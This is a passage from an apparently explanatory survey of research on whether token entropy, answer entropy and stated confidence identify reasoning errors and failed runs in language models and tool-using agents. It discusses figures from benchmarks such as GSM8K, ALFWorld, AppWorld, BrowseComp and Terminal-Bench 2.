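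Suppose a model gives the answer 12 a probability of 0.6 and the answer 18 a probability of 0.4, and that one step of reasoning changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. Answer entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.33 nats. If 12 is right, Δ is ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41. If 18 is right, Δ is ln(0.1/0.4) = −1.39. The loss is larger than the gain because Δ depends on the ratio of the probabilities, and the right answer's probability falls by a factor of 4 in the second case but rises by a factor of only 1.5 in the first. If all entropy-reducing steps matched one of these two cases, more than 77% of them would have to favor the right answer for the assumption to hold.

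Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues acknowledge that testing the assumption directly would take too many samples. Instead, they sampled continuations at several points in each chain and computed the correlation between answer entropy and the surprisal of the right answer. A positive correlation means the right answer tends to become more likely as entropy falls. They tested 16 open models on GSM8K, SVAMP (arithmetic word problems), ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and the algebra part of MATH (competition problems).

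Six of the models were tested both as a base version, which has only learned to predict text, and as a version further trained to follow instructions. The further training raised the correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons. The table shows four of the six models on two of the datasets.

| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned | MATH, base | MATH, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.53 | 0.52 | −0.56 | 0.21 |
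| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

A controlled fine-tuning experiment had the same effect, which suggests that the training itself is responsible. The proposed explanation is that training on ordinary text rewards a model for making the next words predictable, while training on worked solutions also rewards it for reasoning that leads to the right answer.

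Trained models may also have higher correlations between entropy and surprisal partly because they are right more often. If only two answers are possible and the right one has more than half the probability, making it more likely lowers both entropy and the right answer's surprisal. If the wrong answer is ahead, making the right one more likely still lowers its surprisal but raises entropy. A positive correlation then mostly shows that the right answer was ahead for much of the chain. The relation is looser with more answers, but a tester should still check an agent's accuracy on similar tasks before treating low answer entropy as a good sign.

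Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute the low correlations on MATH to problems that are too hard for small models. This explanation fits the table, but it doesn't fit two specialized models they tested well. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was trained for maths, had a correlation of −0.54 on MATH, and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had −0.77, the lowest value for any model on any dataset. One possible cause is that they count any continuation without a readable answer as a special "null" answer. If long chains often reach the length limit before answering, "null" gets most of the probability, and entropy is low even though the model hasn't converged on an answer.

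### The sudden drop

In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) prompted the model to give its answer immediately after each reasoning step and averaged the token entropy over that answer. This average measures the model's uncertainty about the words it would write if it stopped reasoning there. Unlike answer entropy, it leaves out the different ways the reasoning might continue, but it takes less compute because it needs only one short answer per step.

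On 100 problems from coding, maths, science and logic, this entropy stayed high for a while and then fell sharply. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, fewer than 20% of early answers were right before the drop and more than 60% after. The drop came about a third of the way through the chain on easy problems and just over halfway on hard ones.

The averaged curve probably exaggerates how sudden the drop is, because Xu and colleagues aligned the chains at their steepest drop before averaging. Aligning random fluctuations that way would also produce a dip. But Xu and colleagues also show individual chains, and the alignment doesn't explain why accuracy rises so much.

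Chains with an earlier drop in entropy were more often right. The correlation between how late the drop came and accuracy was −0.45 for the weakest of three models and −0.26 for the strongest. Problem difficulty could explain some of this, since hard problems have later drops and more wrong answers. The drop is also far from a guarantee, because if 60% of the answers after it are right, the model is confident but wrong in the other 40%.

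### Level and shape

The average entropy of a chain depends on mistakes, but also on the problem, the model and how freely the text could be worded. In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) tested whether it is better to choose the chain with the lowest average entropy or to look at how entropy varies across a chain's steps. They sampled five chains per question and picked one by a fixed rule. They computed the mean token entropy of each step, then rescaled these values from 0 for the chain's lowest step to 1 for its highest. They defined a jump as a change between neighboring steps more than three standard deviations from the average change. Rescaling removes the absolute level of entropy, so the rules based on jumps or spread use only the relative differences between steps.

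The table averages their results over three reasoning models and four sets of maths problems, with equal weight for each combination.

| Chain picked | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Any of the five | 39.7% |
| Lowest entropy | 39.2% |
| Fewest jumps | 43.4% |
| Most jumps | 35.4% |
| Entropy spread most unevenly over the steps | 41.3% |
| Entropy spread most evenly over the steps | 37.3% |

Picking the chain with the fewest jumps in entropy gained almost four points, while picking the one with the lowest entropy was no better than picking at random. On average, entropy in correct chains fluctuated at first and then settled toward zero, while in wrong chains it stayed noisy throughout. A chain that settles this way has few jumps but a large difference in entropy between its early and late steps, so entropy can change smoothly and still be spread unevenly over the chain.

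The evidence for an uneven spread is weaker than the evidence for few jumps. For one of the three models, a distilled Llama-8B, the chains with the most uneven spread were right 28% of the time, against 29% for all chains. The jump rule's weakness is that it counts jumps without dividing by the number of steps, so it probably favors short chains, and Zhu and colleagues found that wrong chains tend to be long.

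Ma and colleagues also found that low entropy was a poor way to choose an answer. When they sampled six responses per problem, picking the response with the lowest average entropy was less accurate than a majority vote in seven of nine combinations. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the lowest-entropy response was right 56% of the time and the majority answer was right 87% of the time.

In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, Zhao (2026) made a similar comparison for answer entropy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated one chain for each of 300 GSM8K problems. After every step, Zhao sampled five continuations and computed the entropy of their final answers. A chain is monotone if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

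The 221 monotone chains were right 68.8% of the time and the other 79 were right 46.8% of the time. The total drop in entropy from the first step to the last was almost uncorrelated with correctness (rank correlation −0.06). The drop averaged 0.59 nats in right chains and 0.68 in wrong ones. Zhao suggests that some wrong chains converge quickly on a wrong answer. Easy problems may also contribute, because answer entropy that starts low can't fall far.

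The 22-point gap is probably an overestimate, since three further runs with different random seeds gave gaps of 5, 8 and 14 points. The model's overall accuracy was only 63% in the main run, compared with about 90% on the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems. Accuracy on a random sample of 300 should be within about four points of the full result, so something else must have differed between the runs. The larger runs are therefore a better guide.

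| Times answer entropy rose | Right on GSM8K | Right on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2% | 63.7% |
| 1 | 86.4% | 43.4% |
| 2 | 72.3% | 24.2% |
| 3 or more | 63.9% | 9.7% |

The number of rises was linked to correctness, but among chains with at least one rise, the size of the largest rise was not. Some rises come from sampling alone. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 at every step. Its answer entropy never changes, but an estimate from five samples would rise between neighboring steps about 27% of the time. Longer chains also have more chances to show a rise. In the main run, 81% of chains with up to three steps were monotone, compared with 65% of those with six or more. The link with correctness remained after controlling for chain length, question length and the agreement between three complete solutions.

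Shape is not as clearly better than level as the title suggests. Zhao also ranked the chains by other scores and computed the average error rate as more of the ranked chains are accepted. Lower is better, and random ranking gives 0.398. Monotonicity scored 0.311, answer entropy at the last step 0.313, and chain length 0.310. The total drop in entropy is a poor score, but entropy at the last step and the number of steps each worked about as well as monotonicity.

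A rise in answer entropy was a weak sign of an error. It occurred in 38% of wrong chains and 20% of right ones, for an AUROC of 0.59. Sampling three complete solutions and keeping the problems where they agreed most worked slightly better. When both methods kept the same share of problems, 70.6% of the kept answers were right with sampling, compared with 68.8% with entropy. Sampling also used fewer tokens, about 830 per problem compared with an estimated 1,500 for entropy.

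### Restarting from uncertain passages

A single wrong chain can't show whether the model would make the same mistake again. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, tested this by restarting chains partway through. They used 20 moderately difficult maths problems for each of two base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and took two right and two wrong responses per problem. In each response, they picked 32-token passages with high or low mean token entropy, at similar positions in the chain. They then restarted the model 64 times from just before each passage and recorded how often it reached the right answer.

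| Original response | Model | Right after restart at a calm passage | Right after restart at an uncertain passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Qwen3-4B | 57.8% | 39.0% |
| Right | Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 41.8% |
| Wrong | Qwen3-4B | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| Wrong | Qwen3-8B | 3.2% | 15.9% |

When the model restarted from a passage in a correct response, its success rate was about 20 points lower if the passage had high entropy than if it had low entropy. When the original response was wrong, restarting from a high-entropy passage gave the model a better chance of recovering. Continuations from high-entropy passages also shared far less text with the original. High entropy therefore shows that the outcome was still open, but not whether the chain succeeded or failed.

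Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test, restarting from the last valid segment before a failure. In more than 20% of failed chains, at least one new continuation reached the right answer. One success is an easier standard to meet than an average over 64 restarts, but both results show that some failures come from an unlucky choice rather than missing knowledge. But even at uncertain passages, about 84% of restarts from wrong responses failed again.

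The experiment is small, and it doesn't show whether the mistake lay inside the passage. Entropy may be low in a wrong chain because the model made its mistake earlier and is now working out the consequences. But Yeo and colleagues also found that wrong responses could recover from low-entropy passages if the model was made to take a different continuation from the one it preferred. In those cases, the model could still have reached the right answer, but its confident choice led away from it.

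This is a reason for testers to check flags in successful runs too. If a run succeeded after an uncertain step, restarting it from that step several times shows whether the success was reliable or partly luck.

### How the results fit together

Token entropy is high at forks, where the text could continue in several ways. Models can easily make errors at forks, which explains the entropy spikes at the start of failures. But models also choose correctly at many forks, so most spikes can be harmless even if errors are much more likely there than at other steps.

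Suppose a chain has 20 steps, four of them forks, and the model goes wrong at 15% of forks and 2.5% of other steps. Errors are then six times as likely at forks as at other steps, and 60% of all errors occur at forks. Yet if every fork is flagged, 85% of the flags will be false alarms, and the AUROC will be 0.71. The best AUROC Ma and colleagues found was about the same, so their modest figures are compatible with errors being concentrated at forks.

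Answer entropy should fall as the model gets past the points where its reasoning could branch, and a capable model will usually settle on the right answer. A late drop or repeated rises in entropy suggest that the model is having difficulty with the problem. Comparing entropy between steps of the same chain removes some of the differences in average entropy between problems and models, which is probably why the way entropy changes over a chain can be informative when its average isn't.

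The shape, however, describes the whole chain. Zhao had no labels for single steps, and Gwak and colleagues graded final answers, so neither result shows that the step where entropy jumps is the wrong one. When Ma and colleagues scored single steps by their change in entropy, the results were mostly close to guessing. A tester can reasonably use the shape to decide which chains to read, and token entropy to decide where to start reading. Both should be compared with simple rules, such as reading long chains first and starting at the beginning.

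Neither the level of entropy nor the shape of its curve shows which answer is ahead. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that chains with similar entropy curves can have very different histories. In some failures the right answer never led, while in others, which they call "escapes", it led at first and then fell behind.

A tester who samples continuations to estimate answer entropy can also record the most common answer at each step without further sampling. If the correct answer is known, the step where it stops being the most common is a better place to start looking for the error than the step with the highest entropy. With only a few samples per step, the most common answer can change by chance, so it makes sense to take more samples around the change before concluding that the error is there.

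## Does entropy find errors in agents that use tools?

An agent's results depend on its tools as well as its own choices, so it can be confident in a search that finds nothing. It can also correct its mistakes. If Mei's agent opens the wrong order, notices that the items don't match and opens the right one, the run can still succeed. Identifying wrong steps is therefore a different task from predicting failed runs, and most studies test entropy on only one of them.

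### Wrong steps in a household simulation

Piatrashyn and colleagues, who set thresholds by a review budget, also tested directly whether uncertainty identifies wrong steps. They used the 2,411 labeled steps from their 100 ALFWorld calibration runs. GPT-5.2 had marked 856 of these steps as wrong. The agent ran on Qwen3-80B and wrote each step in two calls, first its reasoning and then a single command. The table shows the AUROC of three scores for the reasoning and for the command.

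| Score | On the action | On the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Sequence probability | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Perplexity | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Entropy probably did better on the action partly because the prompt told the agent to copy exactly one line from a list of permitted commands, so its wording couldn't vary. Token entropy then depends almost entirely on which command the agent will choose, which makes it close to candidate entropy measured after the reasoning. In the reasoning, the agent can express the same thought in many ways.

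Sequence probability did nearly as well on the agent's reasoning as on its action. But longer text gets a lower sequence probability, so if the agent writes longer reasoning when it is stuck, length alone could produce much of the 0.68.

Sampling the action several times didn't help. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.67, and a simple count of distinct meanings had an AUROC of 0.55. When an agent chooses from a fixed list, a single pass already gives the probabilities that repeated sampling can only estimate.

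The labels should be treated with some caution because they mostly identify unproductive behavior, which is only one kind of mistake, and Piatrashyn and colleagues report no comparison with human judgments. The judge saw the entire run and was told to accept any reasonable exploration and to reject steps that repeated an action without benefit, returned to a fully explored place, handled irrelevant objects or wandered. Opening an empty cabinet therefore counts as right the first time but wrong after that.

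The AUROC also pools steps from all the runs. An ALFWorld run fails only when it reaches the 50-step limit, so every failed run has 50 steps. The same model succeeded on 68% of 400 other tasks. If it did equally well on the labeled tasks, 32 failed runs supplied 1,600 of the 2,411 steps.

The pooled AUROC of 0.71 doesn't show how well entropy ranks the steps within a failed run, which is what a tester examining that run needs to know. Suppose that half of the 1,600 steps in failed runs were wrong, that the other 56 wrong steps were in successful runs, and that entropy, which varies within real runs, was instead 0.5 at every step of a failed run and 0.1 at every step of a successful one. The AUROC would still be 0.71, even though entropy could not distinguish any step from the others in its run.

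VeriLA, a 2025 evaluation framework, used entropy as one of several features for checking the nodes of an agent's plan. A combined check may be more useful to a tester than entropy alone, but its accuracy doesn't show how much entropy contributes.

Comparing several actions at the same step avoids the pooling problem. In *From Sequence to Structure*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents sample several actions at each step and carry out the one with the lowest uncertainty. They tested four models on two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. Choosing by entropy beat choosing at random in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. The average success rate rose from 13.3% to 15.9% on Terminal-Bench 2 and from 21.2% to 23.2% on GAIA.

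The direction of the effect is consistent, but Terminal-Bench 2 has only 89 tasks, so the average gain is about two tasks per model. Choosing the lowest-entropy action may also work partly like lowering the temperature, because it steers the agent away from unusual continuations.

### Handing uncertain steps to a larger model

If high uncertainty marks bad decisions, a stronger model should help most at those steps. Piatrashyn and colleagues tested this by letting a large model take over from Qwen3-80B, either at steps with high perplexity or at random steps. The table shows success rates on the 400 ALFWorld tasks.

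| Large model | Small model alone | Large model alone | Takeover at random steps | Takeover at high perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 78.3% | 77.0% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-480B | 68.3% | 79.3% | 76.0% | 79.0% |

Both kinds of takeover called the large model almost equally often. With GPT-5.2, random takeovers gained 8.7 points, and using perplexity to time them added another 3.8. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a second model step in, whatever the timing, perhaps because this breaks the agent out of a loop. With 400 tasks, a difference of three or four points could be partly due to chance.

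The comparison between mean token entropy and random takeovers is clearer on MiniGrid, where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal square. With GPT-5.2 as the large model, both scored 93.0%, but entropy needed fewer calls to the large model (765 compared with 892). Perplexity scored 95.0%. With Qwen3-235B as the large model, entropy scored 93.0% and random takeovers scored 90.0%.

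The results from Piatrashyn and colleagues support a modest advantage for choosing steps by uncertainty, and the advantage is more consistent for perplexity than for entropy. They write that uncertainty-guided takeovers beat random ones in every combination, but the tie shows that this isn't true of every score.

### The wrong step and the step worth correcting

Takeover experiments test only the steps that a trigger selects. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) instead tried a correction at every step except the last. They tested two agents, built on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on three benchmarks: ALFWorld, AppWorld (writing code to operate simulated apps) and WebShop (buying a product in a simulated store).

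For each of 1,864 runs, they replayed the run up to a given step, inserted a message and let the agent continue to the end. The message was one of four kinds:

- the agent's own reflection on its progress
- a critic's feedback
- the next action, written by a stronger model
- advice based on past failures

This produced about 82,000 continuations. The gain from correcting a step is the new run's final score minus the original run's.

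They also computed 14 uncertainty scores at every step, all from the model's token distributions. The scores include mean and maximum token entropy, perplexity, and P(True), which is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked to evaluate its own step. If high uncertainty showed where the agent needed help, ranking the steps of a failed run by uncertainty should give roughly the same order as ranking them by gain.

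On AppWorld, the two rankings were nearly unrelated. For advice based on past failures, P(True) had the highest median correlation with the gain, at only 0.15. For each of the 14 scores, the correlation was negative in at least a quarter of the runs. With the Gemma agent, token entropy correlated with the gain in opposite directions depending on whether the message contained advice from past failures or actions from a stronger model.

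This doesn't show that entropy misses wrong steps, because the best step to correct often isn't the wrong one. In runs that a correction could have saved, the first step a model judged wrong was usually in the last third, but corrections helped most in the middle. Correcting a step judged wrong also helped less than correcting one judged right.

A likely reason is that some help is useless if it comes after the error. Reminding Mei's agent about the limit of one return or exchange helps while it is still planning, but not after it has sent the refund. A tester explaining a failure therefore needs to find the error itself, while a developer deciding where to add a reminder may need to look several steps earlier.

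Corrections can also do harm. In successful AppWorld runs, inserting a message at a random step lowered the average score by up to 14 percentage points for the Gemma agent and 32 for the Qwen agent, depending on the kind of message. A false alarm can therefore ruin a live run that was going well, while in testing it takes a few minutes of the tester's time to read.

Li, Duan and colleagues then trained a monitor called VoS on the measured gains, using all 14 scores and the step number. The table compares VoS with ReDAct's trigger, a threshold on perplexity. In both cases, once the run had finished, the program chose a step and continued from there.

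| Benchmark and agent | No correction | Perplexity threshold | VoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0% | 69.3% | 73.4% |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5% | 76.1% | 85.2% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5% | 64.9% | 78.4% |

Some of these gains come from running the agent again. On ALFWorld, a monitor that only rewound runs, without adding a message, gained 4.6 points with Gemma and 9.4 with Qwen. The remaining difference suggests that the scores contain useful information that a threshold on one of them doesn't capture. But extracting it took tens of thousands of continuations, and the monitor has to be trained separately for each benchmark and agent.

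### Does entropy predict a failed run?

Runs are easier to label than steps because the benchmark grades them. On AppWorld, a classifier that combined all 14 scores detected failed runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for the Gemma agent and 0.71 for the Qwen agent. Li, Duan and colleagues found that the scores that best detected failed runs were not the best at ranking steps by gain. Across the 14 scores, the correlation between performance on the two tasks was −0.12 for one agent and −0.41 for the other.

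Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test on long runs in *Last Step Matters*. They gave five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, a search engine and a tool for reading web pages. The questions came from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online; its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh; and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. Each model attempted every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt. A model judge compared the final answers with the correct ones.

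At each step, the agent also had to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows how well several scores identified failed runs after they had ended. The averages weight the 15 combinations of model and benchmark equally.

| Score | Lowest and highest AUROC | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated at the last step | 0.74–0.92 | 0.84 |
| Highest entropy of any single token | 0.61–0.76 | 0.70 |
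| Token entropy of the most uncertain step | 0.47–0.75 | 0.66 |
| Token entropy of the last step | 0.42–0.86 | 0.66 |
| Token entropy averaged over all steps | 0.27–0.74 | 0.57 |

Stated confidence did best by a wide margin. Among the entropy scores, the highest single-token value was the most consistent, while entropy at the last step was excellent for some models and useless for others. Average entropy over the run did worst. For DeepSeek-V3.2, its AUROC was between 0.27 and 0.38, so failed runs usually had lower average entropy than successful ones, and a tester who read the highest-entropy runs first would see most of the failures last. Failed runs may have lower entropy because a stuck agent repeats similar searches, which are easy to predict.

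The two scores based on a maximum tend to rise with the length of a run, because a longer run has more chances to contain one high value. If failed runs are longer, these scores can flag them even when their steps are no more uncertain. A fair test would check whether the scores predict failure better than the number of steps does.

Entropy over final answers did much better than token entropy. For two of the models, Li, Yu and colleagues grouped the answers from the eight attempts by meaning and computed the entropy across the groups. This answer entropy had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.84 for stated confidence and 0.71 for the token entropy of the most uncertain step. On HLE, it beat stated confidence for both models. However, it requires eight complete runs and gives one value per question, so it can identify questions the agent answers unreliably but can't separate a good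 run from a bad one on the same question.

### Why early signals are weak

The scores are much less informative before the run ends. Li, Yu and colleagues took runs of at least 11 steps, cut them off at different points and tried to predict the outcome from the steps before the cut. No score had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through the run, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the run. The average AUROC of stated confidence then jumped to 0.85 at the last step. Classifiers that combined five scores did no better than stated confidence alone at any point.

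The wording of the confidence question could be part of the reason, but it is probably not the main cause. In the main experiment, the agent rated whether its next tool call would find useful information, not whether the run would succeed. When Li, Yu and colleagues asked one of the models about the final answer instead, the pattern was the same.

They attribute this to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one example, the agent has to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first runs two searches for headmasters who became ambassadors, stating 70% confidence and then 65%. It then searches for the Nobel laureate instead, combines the clues and finds the right person. Its confidence in the first two searches had little to do with the answer because it dropped that approach.

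Switches were counted by searching the agents' text for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". In 200 hand-labeled runs, almost every switch this search detected was real, but it missed about a quarter of the switches, so the frequencies below are probably too low.

| Benchmark | Average switches per run | Runs with at least one switch |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 8.5 | 87% |
| BrowseComp-zh | 4.7 | 70% |
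| HLE | 1.3 | 37% |

The correlation between stated confidence and success was below 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. Difficult questions might cause both more switching and worse confidence estimates, so Li, Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison within groups of similar difficulty. On questions of medium difficulty, for example, the AUROC rose from 0.54 just before the last switch to 0.82 five steps after it.

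This evidence fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. Steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has often found a possible answer. The rise could occur because the agent has more evidence, whether or not it has changed direction. A tester can identify the last switch in a finished log, but not while the agent is still running.

In coding tasks, commands can change files, so an early mistake may remain. On Terminal-Bench 2, agents switched in 50% of runs and averaged 2.1 switches. Halfway through a run, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models, well above the figures for web research. This supports the idea that early uncertainty is more informative when actions have lasting effects, although the experiment measured stated confidence, not entropy.

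Observing the agent's behavior may work better than either. Li, Yu and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.1, look for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches, in BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7. Halfway through a run, GLM-5.1's assessment had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's stated confidence. By the end, stated confidence did better, with 0.93 compared with 0.81. The study tested only one pair of models on one benchmark, but a tester can look for repeated searches in a log without token probabilities.

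### Stepping in or starting again

Li, Yu and colleagues also compared two ways of using stated confidence to improve results. The first, AUQ, checks the agent's confidence at every step and has the agent reflect and replan when it falls below 80%. The second, BrowseConf-Neg, checks confidence only at the final answer. If it is below 90%, the method restarts the task and tells the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong, for up to ten runs in total.

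With a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy than reflection for both models on all three benchmarks, and accuracy kept rising with more restarts. But timing isn't the only difference between the methods, since a restart discards the agent's whole history while reflection keeps it. Restarting runs at random would help show how much of the gain comes from the confidence signal.

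Timing had a clearer effect on how well the same 90% threshold identified failed runs. At the end of a run, it flagged 76% of the failed runs, and 88% of the runs it flagged had failed. Halfway through, it flagged 96% of the failed runs, but only 64% of the runs it flagged went on to fail. Since 62% of all runs failed, the early flags were barely more accurate than flagging runs at random.

### Passing uncertainty from step to step

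A step can have low entropy and still be wrong because it relies on an earlier mistake. Ma, Cao and colleagues try to account for this with RUPA, a method that represents the agent's run as a graph. The nodes are the agent's steps, the tool results and the user's messages. Links connect each step to the earlier events it may depend on.

RUPA first sets each agent step's uncertainty to its predictive entropy over tokens. A tool result gets high uncertainty if it contains an error, is empty or conflicts with other feedback. RUPA then adds uncertainty from linked events within the last five steps. Links have a strength of 0.95 for repeated actions, 0.85 for feedback from the environment and 0.35 if they only reflect the order of events. A link's weight falls by a fifth for each additional step between the events.

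Suppose Mei's agent writes a step with an entropy of 0.1. The event just before it has an uncertainty of 0.1, and a failed database lookup two events back has 0.8. If nothing else affects the weights, they are 0.35 for the first event and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for the second. The weighted average of the two uncertainties is

(0.35 × 0.1 + 0.68 × 0.8) / (0.35 + 0.68) = 0.56.

RUPA multiplies this by 0.7 and adds it to the step's own entropy, which raises the score from 0.10 to 0.49. A second term, for the recent trend, raises it further. The score correctly shows that the agent is building on a failed lookup, but a tester who reads only the highest-scoring step could think the problem started there.

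Ma, Cao and colleagues tested how well RUPA predicts failed runs on GAIA, Terminal-Bench 2 and τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The table shows the average AUROC over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Predictive entropy | RUPA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

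RUPA improved on entropy for every model, but the choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. Plain entropy with Gemma-4-31B had a higher AUROC than RUPA with any other model. On τ²-bench with GPT-OSS-120B, RUPA did worse than an older method called UProp, with an AUROC of 0.58 compared with 0.72.

To check whether the graph contains information that entropy lacks, Ma, Cao and colleagues grouped MiniMax-M2.7's GAIA runs by entropy and compared runs within each group. In the lowest-entropy group, probability-based scores had an AUROC of about 0.5, as expected when all the runs have similar values, while RUPA's was about 0.85. Some failures with low token entropy therefore leave other signs in the log. The size of the effect is uncertain because this is one group from one model and benchmark, and RUPA's AUROC over all of that model's GAIA runs was 0.74.

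Removing the graph lowered RUPA's average AUROC for MiniMax-M2.7 from 0.72 to 0.68, and replacing the graph's links with random ones had a similar effect. No test kept the graph but removed entropy. In failed runs, the riskiest steps were nearly always repetitive, so repetition and tool errors might explain much of the result without token probabilities.

A preliminary experiment in the same study shows why the direction of a score needs checking. With Qwen3.5-27B on τ²-bench, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.21 for airline tasks and 0.30 for retail tasks. Ma, Cao and colleagues describe these results as close to random, but reversing the score would give about 0.8 and 0.7. In the main results, the same kind of score has an AUROC of 0.55 for this model and benchmark, so the steps may have been combined differently.

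### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run

Multiplying the confidence in each step, including confidence derived from entropy, can give the wrong figure for the whole run, as in the coin example from Lin and colleagues. They trace the error to the correlation between steps. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

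where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If both steps succeed 90% of the time and are independent, the run succeeds 81% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, it succeeds 85.5% of the time, and with a correlation of 1 it succeeds 90% of the time.

The correct calculation uses the chance that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. With a correlation of 0.5, the second step succeeds 95% of the time after a successful first step, so the chance that both succeed is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. The gap between this result and the estimate that assumes independence grows with the number of steps. A run of twenty steps that each succeed 90% of the time has a 12% chance of success if the errors are independent, but a 90% chance if they all occur in the same tenth of runs.

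These formulas assume that one wrong step makes the whole run fail, which is often untrue for agents. In the ALFWorld data, about 64.5% of steps were right and runs averaged 24 steps. If the steps were independent and every error made the run fail, about 3 runs in 100,000 would succeed. The success rate on the test tasks was 68%. Many of the wrong steps were harmless detours, and the errors were probably concentrated in a minority of runs.

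Lin and colleagues discuss a different definition, under which a step is right if the task can still succeed after it. A run then succeeds exactly when all its steps are right, and a harmless detour no longer counts as an error. A tester can't determine this label from the log, but can estimate it by restarting the agent several times from just after the step. A few failed restarts don't prove that success has become impossible, however.

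Calibration also has to hold at each stage of a run. Suppose an agent reports a 60% chance of success at both step 10 and step 40, but 70% of the runs that reach step 10 succeed and only 30% of those that reach step 40 do. If three quarters of the records come from step 10, the pooled success rate is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%, so the agent looks perfectly calibrated even though it is far too confident at step 40.

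Lin and colleagues found this problem in real runs of up to 50 steps by four models. Pooling all the stages hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

The strong results for stated confidence in web research are consistent with this, because they concern ranking at the last step. The same agents were badly calibrated. Li, Yu and colleagues measured an average stated confidence of 77% halfway through the task, compared with a success rate of 31%. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, still much too high. Stated confidence can also be too uniform for ranking. The Gemma agent tested by Li, Duan and colleagues reported complete confidence at 86% of its steps.

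### What explains the different results

Results differ between studies partly because the agents' actions take different forms. When an agent copies a command from a list, its token entropy mainly reflects the choice between commands. A search query or a block of code can be written in many equivalent ways, which adds entropy without affecting the decision. GRUET merges equivalent actions, so it may measure uncertainty about the decision better than token entropy does.

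The lasting effects of an agent's actions also matter, but they don't explain everything. If they made entropy more informative in general, it should predict failure better on Terminal-Bench 2, where commands change files, than on GAIA. Averaged over the six models that Ma, Cao and colleagues tested, it did slightly worse, with an AUROC of 0.60 on Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.66 on GAIA. These figures cover whole runs, though, so they don't directly test the argument about path switching, which concerns predictions made partway through a run.

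Run length can make an uninformative score look good. In ALFWorld, every failed run lasts 50 steps, so the step count alone separates nearly all failed runs from successful ones. Any score that tends to rise during a run will then predict failure, even if it contains no information about the agent's decisions. Comparing runs of similar length, or steps at similar points in their runs, removes most of this effect.

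The studies also measure errors differently. The judge in the ALFWorld study marked unproductive steps, while the test of the draft-model gate for coding agents counted tool calls that returned an error code. Benchmarks grade the final result, and the experiments with corrections measured whether help at a step would have changed that result. A redundant lookup by Mei's agent would count as an error in the ALFWorld study but not in the coding test, and it might make no difference to the final result, which the other two measures depend on.

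Finally, models differ in ways that none of these factors explains. On the same three benchmarks and with the same formula, entropy had an average AUROC of 0.81 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.49 for GPT-OSS-120B. Neither a model's size nor its success rate clearly predicts how well entropy will work for it. A tester therefore needs a few dozen graded runs from the actual agent to find out whether high entropy goes with failure, success or neither, and should repeat the check when the model changes.

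## Errors that entropy misses and sound steps that it flags

Entropy depends only on how an agent spreads its probability over the options, so it stays low when the agent is confident in a false claim. It rises when several options look good to the agent, even if all of them are sound. Each of the several causes of these missed errors and false flags needs a different check.

### A false belief held firmly

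*Semantic Energy* (2025) compares two questions, one on a topic common in the model's training data and one on a topic rare in it. If five sampled answers to each question agree in meaning, semantic entropy is zero for both, even if all five answers about the rare topic are wrong. The probabilities used to compute the entropy measure how likely an answer is relative to the model's other possible answers, not how likely it is to be true.

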